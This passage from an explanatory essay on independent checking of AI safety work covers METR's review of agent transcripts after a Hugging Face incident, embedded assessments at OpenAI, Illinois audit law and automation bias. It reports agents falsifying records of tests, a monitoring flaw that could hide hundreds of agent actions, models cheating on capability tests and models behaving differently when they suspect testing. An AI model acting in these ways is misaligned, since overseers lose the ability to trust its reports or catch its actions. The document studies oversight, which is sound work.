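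The discovery of the falsified records is harder to attribute to the new data. These records were of small, obvious tests, and the transcripts did not match what the agent had done. They affected about 7% of the final set. At that rate, the earlier 285 transcripts would have included about 20 cases, although OpenAI had selected that set differently. An earlier sweep for deception had not picked them up. The investigators found some examples during follow-up work on the last visit, then created a sweep specifically for tampering, which found the 96 transcripts. The more specific question was therefore probably as important as the additional data. It is unclear whether a person or an AI analyst noticed the first example.

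Human judgement contributed more clearly to getting the data. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for known signs of the break-in. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not tell how complete this selection was, and on August 3 they proposed a broader one. OpenAI initially preferred to keep using the transcripts it had already shared, because collecting the rest would take longer.

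On the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure the gap. They took a random sample of messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and had an analyst search the transcripts for their authors. It found three. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search, so the analyst had missed half of those present, but both results showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and then provided the fuller set.

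The model that did the tracing could probably have suggested such a test if someone had asked it how to check for missing transcripts. The people had already raised that question, and they could ask OpenAI for more transcripts. Extra time and computing power also helped on the later visits, as OpenAI had raised the analysts' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigation therefore can't show exactly how much each factor contributed.

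### Could people have done it unaided?

The investigators say that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Even at a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would total roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. The AI analysis was unreliable, but the realistic alternative was for people to read a tiny part of the material.

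If 7% of all transcripts contained falsified records, a random sample of 30 would have an 89% chance of including at least one. But at a million tokens each, those 30 would take a person about 1,500 hours to read, and a tired reader might not notice the few relevant lines. The AI analysts found at least 96 cases, though they missed others.

The investigators read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but the AI analysts had usually chosen them. This lets people correct a misleading account of an episode only if an analyst has brought the episode to their attention. To look for episodes the analysts ignored, people also need to read passages that no model has selected. The investigators did read some random passages, which is a reasonable way to notice common behaviour missing from the analysts' reports but is unlikely to uncover something that one agent did once.

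## Independent checking and its own weaknesses

In the Hugging Face investigation, more AI review of the first 285 transcripts could not have supplied the thousand or so that were missing. The investigators got those because they could ask OpenAI for them. An outside checker may also know something the author doesn't, as the night operator does in the server example, or hold records the author has never seen. Its incentives may differ too, because a developer about to release a model loses time and money if a review turns up a serious gap, and an outsider with no stake in the release does not.

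Outsiders can learn what the documents leave out by talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing."

How much a checker can add depends on who pays for the work, who grants access and who decides what the public gets to read. The usual arrangements are:

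| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | Developer | Managers | Developer |
| Internal audit | Developer | The board or its committee | Developer |
| Contracted evaluator | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer, by agreement | Evaluator, usually subject to the developer's redactions |
| Regulator | Government, sometimes through fees on the industry | The law | Regulator, within confidentiality rules |

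Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report as a second team, but it has the same employer as the people whose work it checks and probably shares many of their assumptions. Internal audit is further from the work because it answers to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has a similar position. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that doubts whether the foundation's oversight of the company is independent enough.

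An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on its cooperation. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which four companies took part, were more informative for readers because METR could state that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a report mentions no problem because none was found or because the finding was removed.

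### METR's proposal and OpenAI's agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The following month, METR proposed assessing the alignment of a developer's models through a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, to establish the worst outcomes the developer's agents could plausibly cause. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

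METR had already argued in July that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, then try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the training. Both steps would require running the models and analysing training data, because the developer's written account of an incident can't show what the agents would have done in a different situation.

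On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run rather than working from a list fixed by OpenAI, which is an advantage for finding omissions. But the agreement confines the search to one run. As thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

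Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will publish findings as the work progresses. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail about their terms. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

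| | METR and Redwood, July to August | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can agents evade OpenAI's monitoring? | Do models try to subvert alignment or control, and would anyone detect it? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? |
| Length | Three weeks, two researchers | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal code and documents | Selected models, code, training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
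| Staff interviews | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact | One report, which OpenAI may ask to redact; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

One important improvement in the newer terms is that Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold data from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the data is unfavourable.

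The restriction on internal models is more serious. If the worst problem Transluce finds is in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, its public report can't mention the problem, though the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

Apollo's rules on interviews could also hide omissions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that nobody at OpenAI tests for a certain kind of failure. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. It is hard to prove from documents that a test doesn't exist. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

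### The critics and the reasons for the limits

Von Arx complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its own Slack channels for the system card reviews, so Mythos Preview could read more of its company's internal discussion than OpenAI's human assessors will be able to.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a hazard. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, apparently for sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they may discourage others from speaking. Tomek Korbak, one of the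 three, argues that embedded auditing will only work if auditors have an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and outside organisations have their own security problems. METR disclosed two incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to make assessors work on company devices, but a weaker reason to limit which employees they can talk to, since those employees already know the secrets and could leak them anyway.

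Anthropic has given a six-person team from METR employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security specialist quoted in the article, calls this a real step but says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. They would have to keep up with all the documents an employee receives while designing their own tests, and some documents would go unread. Wider access helps, but at some point assessors run out of time to read, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

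### Illinois's audit requirement

All of these arrangements are voluntary. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires an outside audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar transparency laws, but neither state's law requires such an audit.

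The Act requires the developer to hire an independent auditor every year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have appropriate experience and get access to all necessary materials, while following the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Access therefore no longer depends on the developer's goodwill, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins report that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

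The audit concerns the developer's own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the dangers of using models inside the company. An auditor can check whether the developer follows the framework, and thezvi notes that all four of OpenAI's agreements lack such a check. But if the framework omits a hazard, a developer could follow it perfectly and still be exposed. Auditors must also look for "material gaps", according to MS Law Group, which described the bill before Pritzker signed it. If auditors take this to mean only gaps in compliance, they may never ask which hazards the framework omits.

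Other governments are considering audits too. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, and a draft federal bill would have the government license them.

### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl attacks one version of this idea, proposed by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Under Freedman's proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. Developers who opted in would hire a licensed verifier and receive partial protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman hopes this would keep technical facts separate from political decisions.

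Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate each package. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency therefore lost business immediately if it was strict, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten its survival. The agencies had government certification too. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and price in the same way.

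Customers might not correct this. Someone buying a building usually wants strict fire inspections, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their tests.

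The incentive Scholl describes is particularly bad for finding omissions, because a lenient AI auditor can write an entirely true report without looking very hard for what the developer left out. An agency that rated a risky package as safe, by contrast, had to put a wrong rating on paper.

His comparison fits Illinois's paid audits better than it fits METR or Transluce, which take no payment from OpenAI for this work. They are still under some pressure, because they need OpenAI to invite them back. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version in which the private regulator could itself impose meaningful penalties. That would weaken the objection if the regulator used them against the companies that pay it.

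Defenders of independent checking mostly argue that the alternative is worse. METR, quoted in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, considers frequent, independent risk assessment among the most valuable concrete steps developers and policymakers can take. According to thezvi, the OpenAI pilots fall short of Altman's promise but are a worthwhile first step. Scholl's argument shows that a bought certificate can be worthless, but it doesn't really refute this defense. A worthless certificate matters most when it earns the developer something, such as protection from lawsuits, so a weak pilot that earns no such protection can do less damage.

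### Weak tests and assessors who rely on AI

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient needs tests that measure the right thing. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many evaluations of *scheming*, in which an AI secretly does things its developers don't want, relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Cambridge researcher José Orallo says that "the science of evaluation is non-existent". Researchers who build these tests reply that extreme scenarios are meant to show what a model can do in specific circumstances, not to prove that it will do so in ordinary use.

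More recent work has not removed the difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation and that the company therefore relies on proxies. Models are also getting better at spotting artificial tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. When METR tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so two competent auditors could easily report quite different results for the same model.

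Transluce's pilot is a sensible response to this problem because it examines what OpenAI's tests cover instead of just running more. But it will involve so many transcripts that assessors will probably use AI to help read them, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

 

METR's AI analysts ran on OpenAI's model. An outside reviewer who uses a developer's model to read that developer's transcripts loses some of the independence that makes an outside check useful. Using another developer's model would restore some of it, though different models also miss many of the same problems. Hiring more people is difficult. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it struggles to find enough researchers.

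### People who lean on automated advice

A person who checks an AI system's findings may simply accept them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

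| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without any advice.

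An older experiment addresses omissions more directly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events when the aid failed to flag them, and participants without an aid did better at monitoring. The equivalent for the server plan is an engineer who reads the model's list of hazards, agrees with all of it, and doesn't think about the night shift because it isn't on the list. Neither experiment involved language models or safety plans.

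### A procedure that combines the checks

Suppose the server company wants to use a combination of people, models and an outsider to review several hundred plans like the one for overnight maintenance.

It starts by having the night operator and an engineer each write down the hazards they can think of before either sees the model's list. This guards against over-reliance on the model. The two experiments above and the finding that contractors seldom added their own comments after seeing CriticGPT's support this step indirectly, but none of these studies tested whether writing a list first solves the problem. The step takes each person perhaps an hour per plan.

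One way to test an AI reviewer is to delete known precautions from copies of some plans and count how many it notices are missing. Past accidents are a better source of these precautions than the reviewer's own model, which would generate omissions it can already identify. The test needs a fair number of deletions to give a precise estimate. If the reviewer finds three out of five, its measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. With 30 out of 50, the interval narrows to between 45% and 74%. Building the test set takes skilled work, and the score doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds kinds of omission that nobody thought to plant.

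A different model then reviews each original plan in a fresh session, without seeing the author's reasoning. This addresses the shared context and, in part, the shared weights. In Song's experiment, which did not use real safety plans, adding a different model's review found more of the planted errors than adding a second review by the same model, though perhaps mainly because the other model was a better reviewer. The extra review takes little computing, but somebody has to read the additional false alarms.

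A person who knows the system reviews any hazard that appears on one list but not another. A majority vote would discard the night-shift hazard if only the operator had noticed it. Wen and colleagues' results support using a human judge rather than a model. At ten minutes each, 40 disputed hazards would take nearly seven hours. The company can hide who raised each hazard so that the judge doesn't defer to the model, but whether this helps with omissions is untested.

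If every list omits a hazard, the lists won't disagree about it, so the last step is for an outsider to read a random sample of the plans that passed. METR's random sample of messages at OpenAI served the same purpose and showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. If 5% of the company's approved plans have a serious omission, a sample of 60 has at least a 95% chance of including one. If the outsider would recognise only half of such omissions, the sample has to be about 120 plans to give the same chance of finding one, which would take an expert 240 hours at two hours per plan.

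These experiments tested parts of the procedure but not the whole sequence. A fair trial would assign some plans to the full procedure and others to expert review without AI, with equal staff hours for both. A separate team would then look for serious omissions in both groups.
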